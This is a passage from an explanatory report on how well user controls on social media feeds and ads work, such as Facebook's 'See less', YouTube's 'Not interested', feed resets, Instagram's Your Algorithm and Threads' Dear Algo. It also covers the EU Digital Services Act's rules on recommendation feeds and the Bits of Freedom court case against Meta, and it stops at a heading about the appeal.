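Castleman and Korolova report that the control worked less well for women aged 25 to 45, the group most likely to be new parents. Among people who marked parenting "See less", the share of parenting ads rose from 15.5 to 18.3 percent for these women and fell from 18.7 to 4.1 percent for everyone else. The difference was significant at the researchers' chosen threshold.

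This is what one would expect if Facebook's predictions outweigh the user's request, because age and gender still help predict what someone is interested in after the interest is removed. But everyone in this comparison had pressed the button, and the women's ads may have increased regardless because advertisers were targeting young mothers more heavily during those weeks. For weight control, ads increased more among people whose age and gender did not suggest an interest, though that difference wasn't significant.

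### What "Why am I seeing this ad?" leaves out

A user might hope Facebook will show which setting to change. Since 2014, Facebook has attached to its ads a "Why am I seeing this ad?" explanation that lists choices the advertiser made. In 2023 it added a section on the user's own activity. If the explanation lists an interest in pizza, the user can mark that topic "See less". If it includes a visit to a shop's website, the user can leave that shop's audience.

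Most of the ad explanations that Castleman and Korolova collected mentioned neither an interest nor activity. They looked at ads for local services, such as a clinic or an event in a particular town, where the reason for showing the ad should be easy to state. For 67 percent of these ads, the explanation was generic, listing only attributes such as being over 18 and living in the United States. Another 17 percent mentioned an interest and 16 percent mentioned activity. Explanations were also mostly generic for the 222 ads on parenting or weight control that participants saw in the last round.

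A generic explanation for an ad may describe the targeting accurately. For example, a clinic may have asked only for adults in the United States and left the rest to Meta. But the clinic's choices don't explain why Meta picked this particular user out of about 200 million people, which is what she wants to know.

Castleman and Korolova believe that Advantage+ causes the generic explanations and limits the effect of "See less", but they acknowledge that they can't tell which ads used it because Facebook doesn't disclose this. Advantage+ can't be the only cause, since Joanna's ads came back in 2021, before Advantage+ Audiences existed. Delivery by prediction was enough to cause the problem, and Advantage+ probably makes it more common by letting more advertisers run ads without selecting interests.

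"See less" may have had some effect on targeting. Among ads on a rejected topic, explanations that mentioned activity were more common for people who had pressed the button, possibly because the control stopped advertisers from using the interest but still let them target people who had visited their sites. This is weak evidence, because the researchers' instructions to visit those sites complicate the comparison.

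### Ad settings since these tests

Instagram's help page lists ad preferences, which cover topics, and a separate setting that determines whether Meta shows ads based on activity information from its advertising partners, such as visits to other companies' websites. This setting comes closer to the cause of Joanna's trouble, because it limits the data Meta uses and not just the labels advertisers select. But Castleman and Korolova didn't test it, and Meta still has data on everything the user does on its own apps.

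Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025 it would personalise content and ads using people's interactions with its AI features, including conversations with its chatbot. It said people could adjust the results through their ad preferences. However, Nusca (2025) reports in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users can't opt out, although Meta automatically excludes some conversations. If a father marks parenting "See less" and then asks the chatbot to compare pushchairs, Meta has his request for fewer parenting ads and evidence that parenting may interest him. The tests from 2021 to 2024 can't show which would have more effect on the ads he sees, because they predate the change.

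Google replaced its Ad Settings page with My Ad Center in 2022, so the dating experiment tested a control that no longer exists in that form. On TikTok, the relapse audit covered ordinary videos in the feed, not the ad settings. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well either company's current ad settings work.

The newest evidence on Meta's ad delivery shows that Meta can change delivery when it has to, though it comes from an audit of discrimination rather than user controls. Under the 2022 settlement, Meta built a system that checks whether the people who see a housing ad match its eligible audience by gender and estimated race. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system applies a multiplier to the ad's bid for particular users when the audiences don't match.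 Imana and colleagues tested the system by running pairs of identical ads with and without the adjustment. The adjustment made the audiences more balanced, but advertisers paid more for each person they reached.

Meta could use a similar multiplier for topics a user has rejected. In the auction between the clinic and the cookware shop, halving the clinic's bid for this one user would reduce its score from 0.09 to 0.05, and the cookware shop would win with 0.07. Facebook promises fewer ads on a rejected topic, which suggests it may already do something like this, but Instagram's help page mentions only unspecified "adjustments" that could affect the auction.

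## Whether people find, understand and use the controls

Unlike the automated accounts in the audits, a person who wants to get rid of a topic has to learn that the button exists, reach it, guess what it will do, press it often enough and judge whether it worked. People give up at each of these steps. On YouTube, most people who had never used "Don't recommend channel" didn't know it existed.

### Knowing that the control exists

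Alongside their audit, Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. They showed a screenshot of each button so that respondents didn't need to know its name. They kept the answers of the 274 people who passed three attention checks, and weighted these answers by age and gender to match the American adults who use YouTube.

| Control | Knew it existed | Had used it on unwanted recommendations | Average rating out of 5 |
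|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.52 |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.42 |
| Deleting from watch history | 51% | 54% | 3.76 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.10 |

The usage figures cover only people who knew about the control and had received recommendations they didn't want. The ratings come only from people who had used the control to deal with such recommendations.

Based on awareness and usage rates, roughly 65 out of 100 users with unwanted recommendations don't know of "Don't recommend channel", 7 know of it but have never used it, and 28 have used it. For "Not interested", the numbers are 44, 10 and 46. These estimates assume that people with unwanted recommendations are about as likely as other users to know of the buttons.

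Nearly everyone knows about the dislike button, but about 58% of people know about it and have never used it to get rid of unwanted recommendations. Many of them may see a dislike as a comment on the video rather than a request to change their feed. People who have used it for that purpose rated it lowest of the four controls.

Real awareness may be lower than these figures. Recognising a button in a screenshot is easier than remembering it while scrolling, and people who take online surveys for money are probably more familiar with websites than most people. Older users also seem to know the buttons less well. Of the 255 people who answered the question about "Don't recommend channel", at least 111 (44 percent) knew it. The respondents were younger than YouTube's users in general, so the weighting gave older people more influence, which lowered the estimate to 35 percent.

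Learning one app's controls may not help much with another's. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed the five platforms most popular with American teenagers (YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook). He identified nine common types of control, but each was available only on certain platforms, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*. Moy examined only what the platforms offer, so his review can't show how many teenagers know about or use the controls.

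### Reaching it

Users who know about a control still have to get to it. During Mozilla's 2022 experiment, every way of rejecting a recommended video on YouTube took at least two clicks. "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" were in the three-dot menu beside the recommendation. To remove a video from the watch history, a user had to open the history page, find the video and click the X next to it. The dislike button appeared only in the video player, so users had to open a recommended video before they could dislike it, and opening a video can be a sign of interest.

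TikTok users can reach the "Not interested" button through the Share menu or by long-pressing a video, but neither route is obvious. People open the Share menu to send a video to others, which they don't want to do with one they dislike, and nothing on the screen tells them to try a long press. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app also known as RedNote, also puts its "Not interested" option behind a long press.

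To test how much convenience matters, Mozilla randomly assigned some volunteers to a version of its extension without the one-click "Stop Recommending" button, so they could object only through YouTube's own controls. These volunteers gave feedback 37 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 80 times for volunteers who had the button, counting both Mozilla's button and YouTube's controls. Individual volunteers differed so much that this gap was not statistically significant. After Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 23 and 50, and the difference was highly significant.

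The study excluded people because of the behaviour it was measuring, which is usually risky. Here the exclusion probably removed more people from the group with the extra button, which would make the button's effect look smaller than it was. The result is therefore good evidence that an easier control gets more use, at least among people who care enough to install such an extension. But Mozilla's button was also more visible than YouTube's and had a plainer label, so the saved click may not explain all of the extra use. Volunteers who had the button did not watch significantly fewer videos.

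Some of YouTube's other controls were much harder to reach. The design organisation Superbloom, then called Simply Secure, opened a new YouTube account in 2020 and mapped every route a user could take to change recommendations. Superbloom's *Dark patterns in user controls* describes the buttons beside homepage videos as easy to find, but the history controls sent users back to pages they had already visited. Two different pages were called "YouTube History", and links labelled "My Activity" went to different places depending on where the user started. The settings page offered a choice over "what you see on YouTube" but contained no control that changed it.

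Superbloom calls these designs intentional. Its maps document the confusion well, but they don't show that it was intended, because a large company can also end up with settings this confusing by adding pages for years without removing any. The exercise also included no ordinary users, so it doesn't show how many would have got lost.

Researchers have studied the same problem with ad settings. In *Identifying User Needs for Advertising Controls on Facebook*, Habib, Pearman and colleagues (2022) used an online survey and a remote usability study to compare Facebook's ad controls with what users need, and drew up requirements for better ones. In *Less is Not More*, Im, Wang and colleagues (2023) worked on making ad controls easier to find and act on. Jane Im has since suggested that platforms ask people what they need from ad controls and put those options in the menu next to the ad, according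 to *Social media users want more control over ads*, an article from the University of Michigan's School of Information. The woman whose feed filled with ads for clinics could then choose something like "no more ads about this illness" from that menu, without first learning that Facebook has a list of ad topics.

### Predicting what it will do

In Superbloom's walk-through, a user who pressed "Not interested" and gave a reason got a message that YouTube would "tune" her recommendations. The message didn't specify whether she would see less of the video, the channel or the subject. The confirmation after "Don't recommend channel" was much clearer, so YouTube evidently can explain what a control does.

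When platforms explain little about how they work, people form their own informal explanations from using them, which researchers call folk theories. Ghori, Dehpanah and colleagues (2021), in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?*, interviewed 40 people recruited on Reddit, mostly about everyday services such as YouTube, Netflix, Amazon and Spotify. Many explained fairly accurately that the system looks for items like those they had watched or bought, or groups them with similar users and recommends what those users liked.

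People can understand in general how a recommendation system works without knowing what a particular button will do. One participant regularly used "not interested" on scary YouTube videos but had never thought that pressing "like" might affect her recommendations. Another had learned to be careful with the thumbs-down on Pandora, a music service, because pressing it when he disliked a band's cover version of a song could remove the whole band from his playlist. His wife told him that Pandora had a separate way to reject only the track, but he thought it was unintuitive and hard to find.

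The same uncertainty affects the woman who rejects a chemotherapy video. If she fears that the system will treat her rejection as a complaint about everything medical, she may not press the button, because she still wants the exercise videos. If she expects the whole subject to vanish, she will take the next video about treatment as proof that the button is broken. Experts can't help her much because, as Moy wrote, there is "little understanding" of how platforms label content or how the tools change a feed.

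### Steering the feed by watching and skipping

Many people try to control their feeds without using the controls. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Participants often skipped a post quickly, or clicked on one they wanted more of, to influence what the app would recommend. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback, because users mean it as feedback but the platform treats it like any other implicit signal.

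The participants used buttons such as "Not interested" mainly to get rid of inappropriate content and make recommendations more relevant. They used deliberate clicking and skipping mainly to bring more variety into the feed, but also to improve relevance. They probably relied on clicking and skipping for variety because "Not interested" lets a user reject a post but not ask for a different subject.

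In Mozilla's *'Nothing changed'*, the survey and interview part of its 2022 study, respondents described in their own words how they had tried to control their recommendations. Of these, 224 mentioned avoiding or ignoring certain videos, 184 mentioned using the search bar, 73 had created a separate account for certain videos, and 43 had watched some in a private browsing window. Six avoided letting the cursor hover over a video they didn't want. One interviewee logged out of YouTube before watching Super Bowl commercials, so that the commercials wouldn't affect the recommendations, and logged back in afterward.

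There is some evidence that these tactics work. In the TikTok audit, skipping videos reduced an unwanted topic, though usually by less than pressing "Not interested". But steering recommendations through behaviour can mean giving up videos, which pressing a button doesn't require. Several of Mozilla's respondents avoided videos they wanted to watch because they expected YouTube to recommend too many others like them. Even if this keeps similar videos out of the feed, a user who has to do it has little control over what is recommended.

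The platform can also misinterpret a user's attempt to change the feed. Li and colleagues give the example of Ariela, a design student who quickly skips Douyin videos she would normally enjoy, because her feed has become repetitive and she wants more variety. The system may infer only that she no longer likes funny animals. If many people do this, skips and views become less reliable evidence of what people enjoy.

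### Repeating it and judging the result

Mozilla's survey ran from December 2021 to April 2022 and received 2,757 responses from people who had installed its extension. Among those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3 percent felt that their recommendations hadn't changed at all, 27.6 percent noticed a change, and 23 percent described a mixed result. More people saw some effect than saw none, but Mozilla's summary of the study reports that people feel the controls do not change their recommendations "at all".

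As Mozilla acknowledges, these volunteers were not typical users, and many probably already had a complaint. The survey's first question also asked them to recall a time they had tried to control their recommendations, so people who had never wanted to would have had little to write about.

The mixed answers are the most informative about whether people have to keep using the controls. In that group, 23.7 percent wrote that unwanted videos had gone away and then gradually returned. They were about 5 percent of everyone who had used the controls, which is probably an undercount because some people who saw no lasting change described the same thing. Another 9.3 percent of the group said that their recommendations improved only after long, sustained effort, which one person called "an ongoing battle".

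People also differ in what they count as success. One respondent had tried to get rid of music theory videos on her homepage, and their share fell from half to perhaps a sixth. An auditor would record a reduction of about two thirds, but she said her recommendations had only "sort of" changed, because she still had to keep rejecting the remaining videos.

Users can also overestimate a button's effect, because someone who presses it just before a topic fades may give it the credit. Mozilla could have measured how much of the reported change was imaginary by checking how many people in its placebo group also felt that their recommendations had improved. But it invited people to take the survey when they downloaded the extension, before they had used the button.

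This makes the ratings in the Michigan survey harder to interpret. Respondents thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better than "Not interested", while the same team's audit found the reverse. But the respondents' ratings put the four controls in nearly the same order as Mozilla's field experiment, where people used the controls only occasionally. The ratings may therefore be a fair description of what happens after a few presses, which is all most users will have tried.

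The effect of the channel button is also easier to check, because users are more likely to notice a channel coming back than a gradual decline in a topic. In Mozilla's survey, 12.3 percent of the mixed group said that the button mostly blocked the channel but that similar videos appeared from other channels.

### Weight-loss ads and histories of disordered eating

Some people find unwanted content distressing. For *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022) interviewed 21 people about weight-loss ads between December 2020 and March 2021. All had histories of dieting, disordered eating or unhealthy body stigma. The researchers recruited most of them from Reddit communities devoted to Intuitive Eating, which rejects dieting and teaches people to eat according to hunger and fullness. They showed each person a typical ad and six short comics of possible responses, such as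 reporting or muting the ad, and asked which responses the person had tried.

Participants said the ads deepened their anxiety about food and exercise. One believed a quiz in such an ad had led her to start intermittent fasting. Another was too young to buy the weight-loss pills she saw advertised, so she got an older friend to buy them and then suffered physical side effects.

Most participants had tried to make the ads stop, and most thought that muting and hiding them achieved little. One woman said that after hiding an ad she might not see it again, but similar ads kept coming. Some reported ads instead. One participant who reported every weight-loss ad as offensive believed that she eventually saw fewer. Another found that none of the reasons on the form matched hers, since the ad upset her but broke no rule. She wanted to be able to say "I don't want to see this". Many cut down on social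 media or installed ad blockers, although one pointed out that hers didn't work on her phone or television.

Participants had theories about why the ads persisted. A 25-year-old thought she was still getting them because of her searches at 15. Others suspected that following Intuitive Eating accounts led to more of the ads, because an algorithm would detect words such as "diet" and "nutrition" without recognising that the accounts opposed dieting. Gak and colleagues did not collect data on ad delivery, so they could not confirm these explanations. They are plausible, because Facebook's delivery system relies on predictions from past behaviour, but companies also show weight-loss ads to very broad audiences.

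*Online advertising and eating disorders*, by the British eating-disorder charity Beat, reports similar complaints from a larger group. In August 2021, Beat surveyed 182 people with experience of eating disorders. Eighty percent said they saw potentially harmful ads at least once a day, and 64 percent felt personally targeted. People upset by such ads were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may be too high for people with eating disorders in general.

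Some of Beat's respondents asked for a way to opt out of weight-loss ads, and one had looked for such a setting but not found it. Beat's page now explains how to see fewer of these ads on Instagram, using a feature it describes as recent. This feature may not have existed when the respondents asked, or they may have missed it. Castleman and Korolova note that Facebook's "See less" control offers less than an opt-out, even to people who find it.

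A complete block wouldn't suit everyone either. *Impact Ambivalence* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2023) studied how people with eating disorders use online videos and pictures of food, first with 23 participants and then in more depth with 22. The participants watched partly because of the disorder and partly to support their recovery. They would quit when they noticed the harm, then return hoping for the benefits. A system that learns from viewing would infer a recurring interest. The participants needed to keep the content that helped them and remove the rest, which a control that covers all food content can't do.

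### Does low use mean low demand?

A platform could respond that few people use its controls, and that those who don't are presumably content, because users who badly wanted to correct their feeds would look for a way to do it.

Some of the evidence supports this. Most of the people Ghori and colleagues interviewed said they did nothing about irrelevant recommendations. One said she ignored them out of laziness. Yet most participants also believed that giving feedback improves recommendations, and most were happy with recommender systems overall, so it doesn't sound as if useless buttons had discouraged them. Mozilla gave a one-click "Stop Recommending" button on every video to five of its six groups of volunteers, or about 18,900 people. Two thirds of them never used it, although they had installed an extension for controlling YouTube. Some may have uninstalled the extension or forgotten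 about it, but not knowing YouTube's menus can't explain why they didn't use the button.

However, 44 percent of American YouTube users didn't know about the "Not interested" button, so they couldn't choose to use it. Use was high among those who knew about it and had a reason to press it. Mozilla's comparison of feedback rates also suggests that some users want to object but don't because it takes effort. Making the button easier to reach doubled the amount of feedback, which shouldn't have happened if users were content with their feeds.

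The 83 percent usage figure for "Not interested" is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who dislike their recommendations are more likely to look for a button and so learn that it exists. Other people might use it much less, even if they were told about it. Liu and colleagues asked people whether they would have used a button they had not known about, but published results only for people with real experience.

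People may also give up because their objections seemed to achieve nothing (learned futility). Mozilla's respondents and Gak's participants expressed this frustration, but many of them were still trying, at least with new tactics. Neither study followed people over time to see whether disappointing results made them stop.

Frequency of use also doesn't measure how much people care. Someone may badly need a control only once, after a bereavement or a miscarriage. *Ethical User Interfaces* (2021), a survey of Facebook users, found that 70 percent did not feel in control of the information Facebook uses for advertising, while 13 percent did. This control was extremely important to 29 percent and not important at all to 6 percent. More people, 50 percent, thought it extremely important to control what other people can see about them, and 63 percent felt that they could. Control over advertising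 data therefore seems to matter less to people than privacy from one another, but few are indifferent to it.

A platform could test whether people rarely use "Not interested" because they don't know about it or because they have little desire for it. It could show a random half of its users a short notice about the button and where to find it. If ignorance is the obstacle, use should rise and stay higher for months. If demand is low, people would try the button out of curiosity and then forget it.

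Testing for futility would require changing what the button does. The platform could give each press a stronger effect for one randomly chosen group, without telling anyone. If people stop because the button disappoints them, users in that group should keep pressing it for longer. Researchers would have to count presses per unwanted video rather than total presses, because a more effective button leaves fewer unwanted videos to object to. Mozilla's data might already contain part of the answer, since some volunteers had a button that did nothing. If they gave up sooner than the volunteers whose button worked, learned futility would have much better support.

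The platform would also need to ask people, at random moments, whether they had wanted the video they just saw. If those who never press "Not interested" report few unwanted videos, low demand probably explains why they don't use it. If they report as many as everyone else, satisfaction doesn't explain it, though they may think objecting isn't worth the trouble. A trial that moved the button from a menu onto the video could show how many of them would object if it took a single tap.

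## Resets, topic settings and feeds without profiling

A user who doesn't want to reject videos one at a time can reset her recommendations, tell the platform which subjects she wants, or switch to a feed that doesn't use her profile. These options take fewer presses than "Not interested", but each has a drawback. With a reset she loses years of useful recommendations, a request for subjects has to be renewed repeatedly, and a feed that doesn't use her profile isn't tailored to her tastes.

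| Control | What it sets aside | What stays | How long it lasts | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's refresh | The history behind the For You feed | Followed accounts, settings, data on TikTok's servers | Until new viewing builds new interests | Separate settings |
| Instagram's reset | The history behind recommended posts | Followed accounts, unless the user drops them | Until new viewing builds new interests | Separate settings |
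| Deleting YouTube's watch history | The list of watched videos | Subscriptions, other Google activity | Until the user watches more, unless she also turns the history off | Separate settings |
| Topic settings and written instructions | Nothing | The whole history | One to seven days on Threads, often unspecified elsewhere | Separate settings |
| Feed without profiling | Nothing, but the feed stops using the profile | The profile itself | As long as the platform remembers the choice | Separate settings |

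### Starting again with a reset

TikTok's refresh and Instagram's reset, which Meta announced in November 2024, work in much the same way. Trattner notes that users can review the accounts they follow during the reset and unfollow some, but they don't have to. The woman who researched her relative's illness would be wise to review hers. If she still follows a patients' group, its posts will keep appearing, and some of the first posts she views after the reset may be about the subject she wanted to remove from her feed.

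YouTube's closest equivalent to a reset is deleting the watch history. If the user also turns the history off, the home page becomes empty, so videos on the old subject can't appear there, though they can still appear beside a playing video.

A reset changes the data the system holds about a user, but it doesn't change the network that condenses a user's history into a list of numbers. If the user builds up the same kind of history again, the network will produce roughly the same numbers and the system will recommend roughly the same videos.

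This can happen quickly. In the TikTok audits, an interest usually formed within 200 videos, so someone who watches 100 videos a day could rebuild an old interest in two days.

After a reset, a user can skip videos on a topic only when they appear in her feed, and some topics are much rarer than others. If the new feed resembles the baseline feed in the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, a man trying to give up gambling would see a betting video about once in every 67 videos, while someone avoiding cooking would see a cooking video about once in every 12. The audit's accounts didn't have to wait for their topic to appear, because they searched for it. Not searching for a topic after a reset may matter as much as skipping videos about it.

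Resets therefore suit people whose behaviour has already changed. The woman whose scare has passed no longer wants to watch treatment videos, so her new history will differ from her old one. The man with the gambling problem expects to watch whatever betting videos he sees, so a reset will stop them only temporarily. Trattner similarly distinguishes someone who wants a fresh start and may welcome the relearning from someone who has removed one interest and expects it to stay removed.

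The best available test of clearing a history is the Michigan audit of YouTube, in which deleting every video from the watch history still left many antitheist videos on the homepage. The researchers measured this straight after the deletions, so YouTube may not have caught up yet, and we don't know whether the remaining videos would have gone a week later. YouTube may also have used records other than the watch history, such as clicks on recommendations. The audit didn't cover the resets on TikTok and Instagram.

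In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors that recommend "complete, permanent" resets, in Trattner's summary, and feedback with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when it assesses whether a platform meets its duties towards minors. "Permanent" could mean only that the old history never comes back. A teenager who resets her feed and then watches the same videos about dieting could still end up with the same feed, and only the recommendation about lasting feedback would help her.

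### Choosing topics from a list

Topic settings let users change one interest and keep the rest. TikTok's Manage Topics, introduced in 2024, covers only broad subjects. Instagram's equivalent, Your Algorithm, is tailored to each user. In *Instagram's new 'Your Algorithm' tool could boost discovery for brands*, Goodwin describes a list of subjects that Instagram believes "you've been into" lately, which might include thrifting, chess or horror movies. Users can ask for more or less of each subject or add their own.

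Meta began testing the feature on a small group in October 2025 and opened it to all American users in December, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* (2025). It began in Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos, and now also covers the main feed and Explore, the page where people look for new accounts. Users open it through an icon at the top of Reels and can watch sample videos for each subject before deciding. In June 2026 Instagram was testing shortcuts for adjusting it while browsing, according to Mangalam's *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations* (2026).

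The list lets users see some of what the system has inferred about them. The woman with the illness videos might find "cancer treatment" on it and ask to see less of it. But Meta's AI writes the list in words, based on her recent activity, while the recommendation model uses embeddings. The list may therefore omit patterns that still affect her feed. Joanna's experience with Facebook ads is also a reason for caution, since Facebook inferred new health interests after she had switched off the old ones.

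There is little independent evidence on Your Algorithm. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" and later opened Reels to find that the first clip carried that label, though it showed freestyle skiing. The reporter was surprised by how quickly the feed had adjusted, but this was one person asking for more of a harmless subject. A request for more is easier to check than a request for less, because one clip can show that the request got through, while it takes a count over many videos to show that a subject has become rarer.

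Mislabelling matters more when someone has asked to see less of a topic. A skiing video in a snowboarder's feed is a small nuisance. But if the system files a video about hospice care under "family life", a woman who asked to see less about cancer will still see it and conclude that her request failed.

The reporter also tried to add "ads" to the list of things to see less of and got an error message. Instagram did accept "sponsored content" and "AI", but it isn't clear what effect these entries have. The reporter suspected that "AI" would reduce videos about the technology rather than videos made with it. If a platform doesn't explain how it will interpret a phrase, users can be mistaken about what they have asked for.

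TikTok's keyword filters are narrower and more predictable. A filter for "chemotherapy" should remove videos that contain the word, or one of the synonyms TikTok now adds, regardless of how long the user has watched such videos. But the user has to think of the right words, and TikTok can only match words it can detect in or around a video, so a patient's silent video diary captioned "day 12" could get through.

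### Written instructions

Meta went further on Threads with Dear Algo, which let users publish a post addressed to the algorithm saying what they wanted to see more or less of. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, described this as asking for what you want "right now", according to Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*. Each request lasted three days. Meta's examples, reported in PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*, were passing interests, such as wanting more posts during a live basketball game or fewer about a television series the user hadn't watched yet. Users could also repost someone else's request to try it on their own feed.

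Three days may be enough to avoid a spoiler, but a user who wants to hear less about cancer would have to repeat the request about 120 times a year. Everyone who can see her posts would also see the request, and many people would rather put up with the recommendations.

In June 2026 Meta introduced a successor on Threads, also called Your Algorithm, in which the user can choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days. Even at the longest setting, a user with a lasting preference has to renew the request every week. The advantage over "Not interested" is that she knows when the effect ends. If the subject returns on the eighth day, she can renew the request without wondering whether something she watched brought it back.

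The company was open about why people might want this. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, a directory entry that links to a post by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, describes how "our sense of agency gets smaller" as software gets better at predicting what people want. According to the entry, YouTube switched in 2016 to a feed made up mostly of accounts users never chose to follow, and X and Threads did the same in 2023. Instagram added recommendations to the end of its feed in 2020 and mixed them into the rest a year later. This account is the closest thing to an industry admission that control has declined, but it concerns how much of a feed comes from users' own choices and does not measure whether objections used to work better. It also defends the change, arguing that each of these apps would matter much less without it.

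Facebook's version followed on October 13, 2026. In *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that users can add or remove topics, or tell a chatbot in their own words what they like. The control covers the main feed and Reels. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may also ask what they liked or disliked about the post. Meta promises that recommendations will "update in real time".

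The follow-up question could let users say what they objected to, so the system doesn't have to guess. The woman who rejects a video about chemotherapy could write that she still wants exercise videos but nothing about cancer. Trattner gives the example of someone who wants to keep a local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos, which is easier to write in a sentence than to set in a menu. A large language model interprets the answer and could misinterpret it, so Trattner argues that the platform should show the user the interpretation and let her correct it.

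In November 2025, YouTube began testing a similar feature called Your Custom Feed, which put an option beside the home feed where users could type what they wanted to see. It mainly lets users ask for more of something.

Not everyone can use these features. Dear Algo launched in the United States, Instagram initially offered Your Algorithm abroad only in English, and Meta's *User Control* says that the available controls vary by region and device.

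### When the instruction says "less" and the viewing says "more"

Suppose the woman writes to Facebook that she wants to see less about cancer treatment. A week later she can't sleep, and she watches four videos about it to the end. Her viewing now conflicts with her request. According to Trattner, Meta says it combines written instructions with existing signals, so her request alone doesn't determine what she is shown.

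The result depends on how the platform carries out the instruction. In the earlier example with invented scores, a chemotherapy video scored 0.50 and a video about baking bread 0.35. If the platform subtracts 0.20 from everything about cancer treatment, the chemotherapy video falls to 0.30 and ranks below the bread video. Watching four videos to the end might then raise the prediction from 0.50 to 0.60. Subtracting 0.20 now leaves 0.40, so the chemotherapy video ranks above the bread video again, although the instruction is still in force.

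With a filter, the platform would remove videos about cancer treatment before scoring them, as X does with posts containing muted words, and watching more videos on the subject would not bring them back. If the user's request instead expired after seven days and the system still gave the video 0.50, it would return even if she had kept to her resolution and watched nothing on the subject.

None of these is right for every request. "Less" is a matter of degree, and a person who asks for less news about a war probably still wants to hear that it has ended, which a filter would hide from her. Trattner complains that when a system treats an instruction as just another signal, the user can't tell when the instruction will stop having an effect. Someone can reasonably want a platform to learn new interests but stop rebuilding one she has rejected.

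The TikTok relapse audit and the randomised test of Facebook's "See less" are close to this case, but neither involved a written instruction. Such an instruction might work better than "Not interested" because it names the subject, but it might also work less well because a user writes it only once, whereas the objections in the TikTok audit were repeated.

Researchers could test this with the copied accounts that Kaplan's team used. They would give four groups of accounts the same history of watching betting videos. Two groups would write that they wanted less about betting, and two would write nothing. In each pair, one group would then watch every betting video it was shown and the other would skip them. Comparing the two groups that watched would show how much the instruction still reduces betting videos when an account keeps watching them, and comparing the two that skipped would show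 whether it reduces them more than skipping alone. Trattner also proposes checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, which would require running the accounts for weeks.

### What European law requires

The Digital Services Act takes a different approach by letting users choose recommendations without profiling. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommendation systems and how users can influence them. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to choose one and change it at any time, through a control that is directly and easily accessible. Under Article 38, very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer, for each recommendation system, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling.

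The word "each" matters for an app like Instagram, where the home feed and Reels are separate, because the app must offer an unprofiled version of both. But neither article requires a reset, as Trattner points out, or a way to delete one inferred interest. A platform could comply with both articles and still give the woman no way to remove the topic of cancer from her personalised feed.

Platforms have met the duty in different ways. TikTok has let users in the EU switch off personalisation since 2023, and the For You page then shows videos that are popular where they live and around the world. Meta offers a feed of posts from followed accounts, newest first. On TikTok, the woman would lose the language lessons along with the illness videos, and if a celebrity announced a cancer diagnosis, she would see as much about it as everyone else. On Instagram or Facebook, unfollowing an account would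 stop its posts, as it did before algorithmic feeds, but she would have to find new accounts herself.

Ads can still be personalized under these duties, because the Act deals with advertising in other articles. One of those articles bans ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health information. A clinic that targets all women over 30 in a city could still show them its ads in a chronological feed.

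### Bits of Freedom against Meta

The main court case on these articles is about whether a platform has to remember the user's choice. Facebook and Instagram had a chronological feed, but it was hard to find, and Meta switched users back to the profiled feed after they closed the app. Golunova (2025) recounts in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* that Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, complained to the Irish regulator with other European organisations in April 2025. After talks with Meta failed, the group asked a court in Amsterdam for a fast-track order, partly because Dutch parliamentary elections were due on October 29.

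On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled largely for Bits of Freedom. It found that switching users back was a "dark pattern", which article 25 forbids. The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when the user moved to another section or closed and reopened the app. Meta also had to make the option easy to reach on the Facebook home page, in Reels on both platforms and on the home page of Instagram's Android app. It had two weeks to comply or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

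Article 27 gives users the right to select and change an option "at any time" but doesn't state how long a selection lasts. The court, quoted in *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), reasoned that choosing an unprofiled feed takes a deliberate act, so a user who merely moves to another part of the app hasn't deliberately undone it. Having to repeat the choice at every opening also leads to "choice fatigue", which defeats the purpose of the right. Article 27 could be read literally to allow such resets, since users could still choose again at any time. The court's reading seems better, because a choice that expires whenever the user opens her messages is hardly a preferred option.

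The same reasoning would cause problems for other controls. If moving around an app isn't a decision to bring profiling back, then watching one video to the end is arguably not a decision to cancel "Not interested". The court didn't extend its reasoning to that control, and article 27 may not cover it, because pressing "Not interested" doesn't choose between ways of ordering a feed.

#### How quickly Meta complied

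Meta argued that any measures should end with the elections and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri finds these arguments inconsistent and infers that Meta didn't intend to comply. That inference goes too far, because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal acknowledged in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) that making the changes in two weeks had not been realistic, and it had already suspended enforcement until December 31. Meta's own estimate was too long, though, since it made the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months after the first ruling. Around 4 percent of users were to wait until mid-March because of technical faults.

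Since then, most Dutch users have been able to choose a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow, according to Bits of Freedom (2026). Meta made the changes only in the Netherlands, where the ruling applies.

#### What the appeal decided

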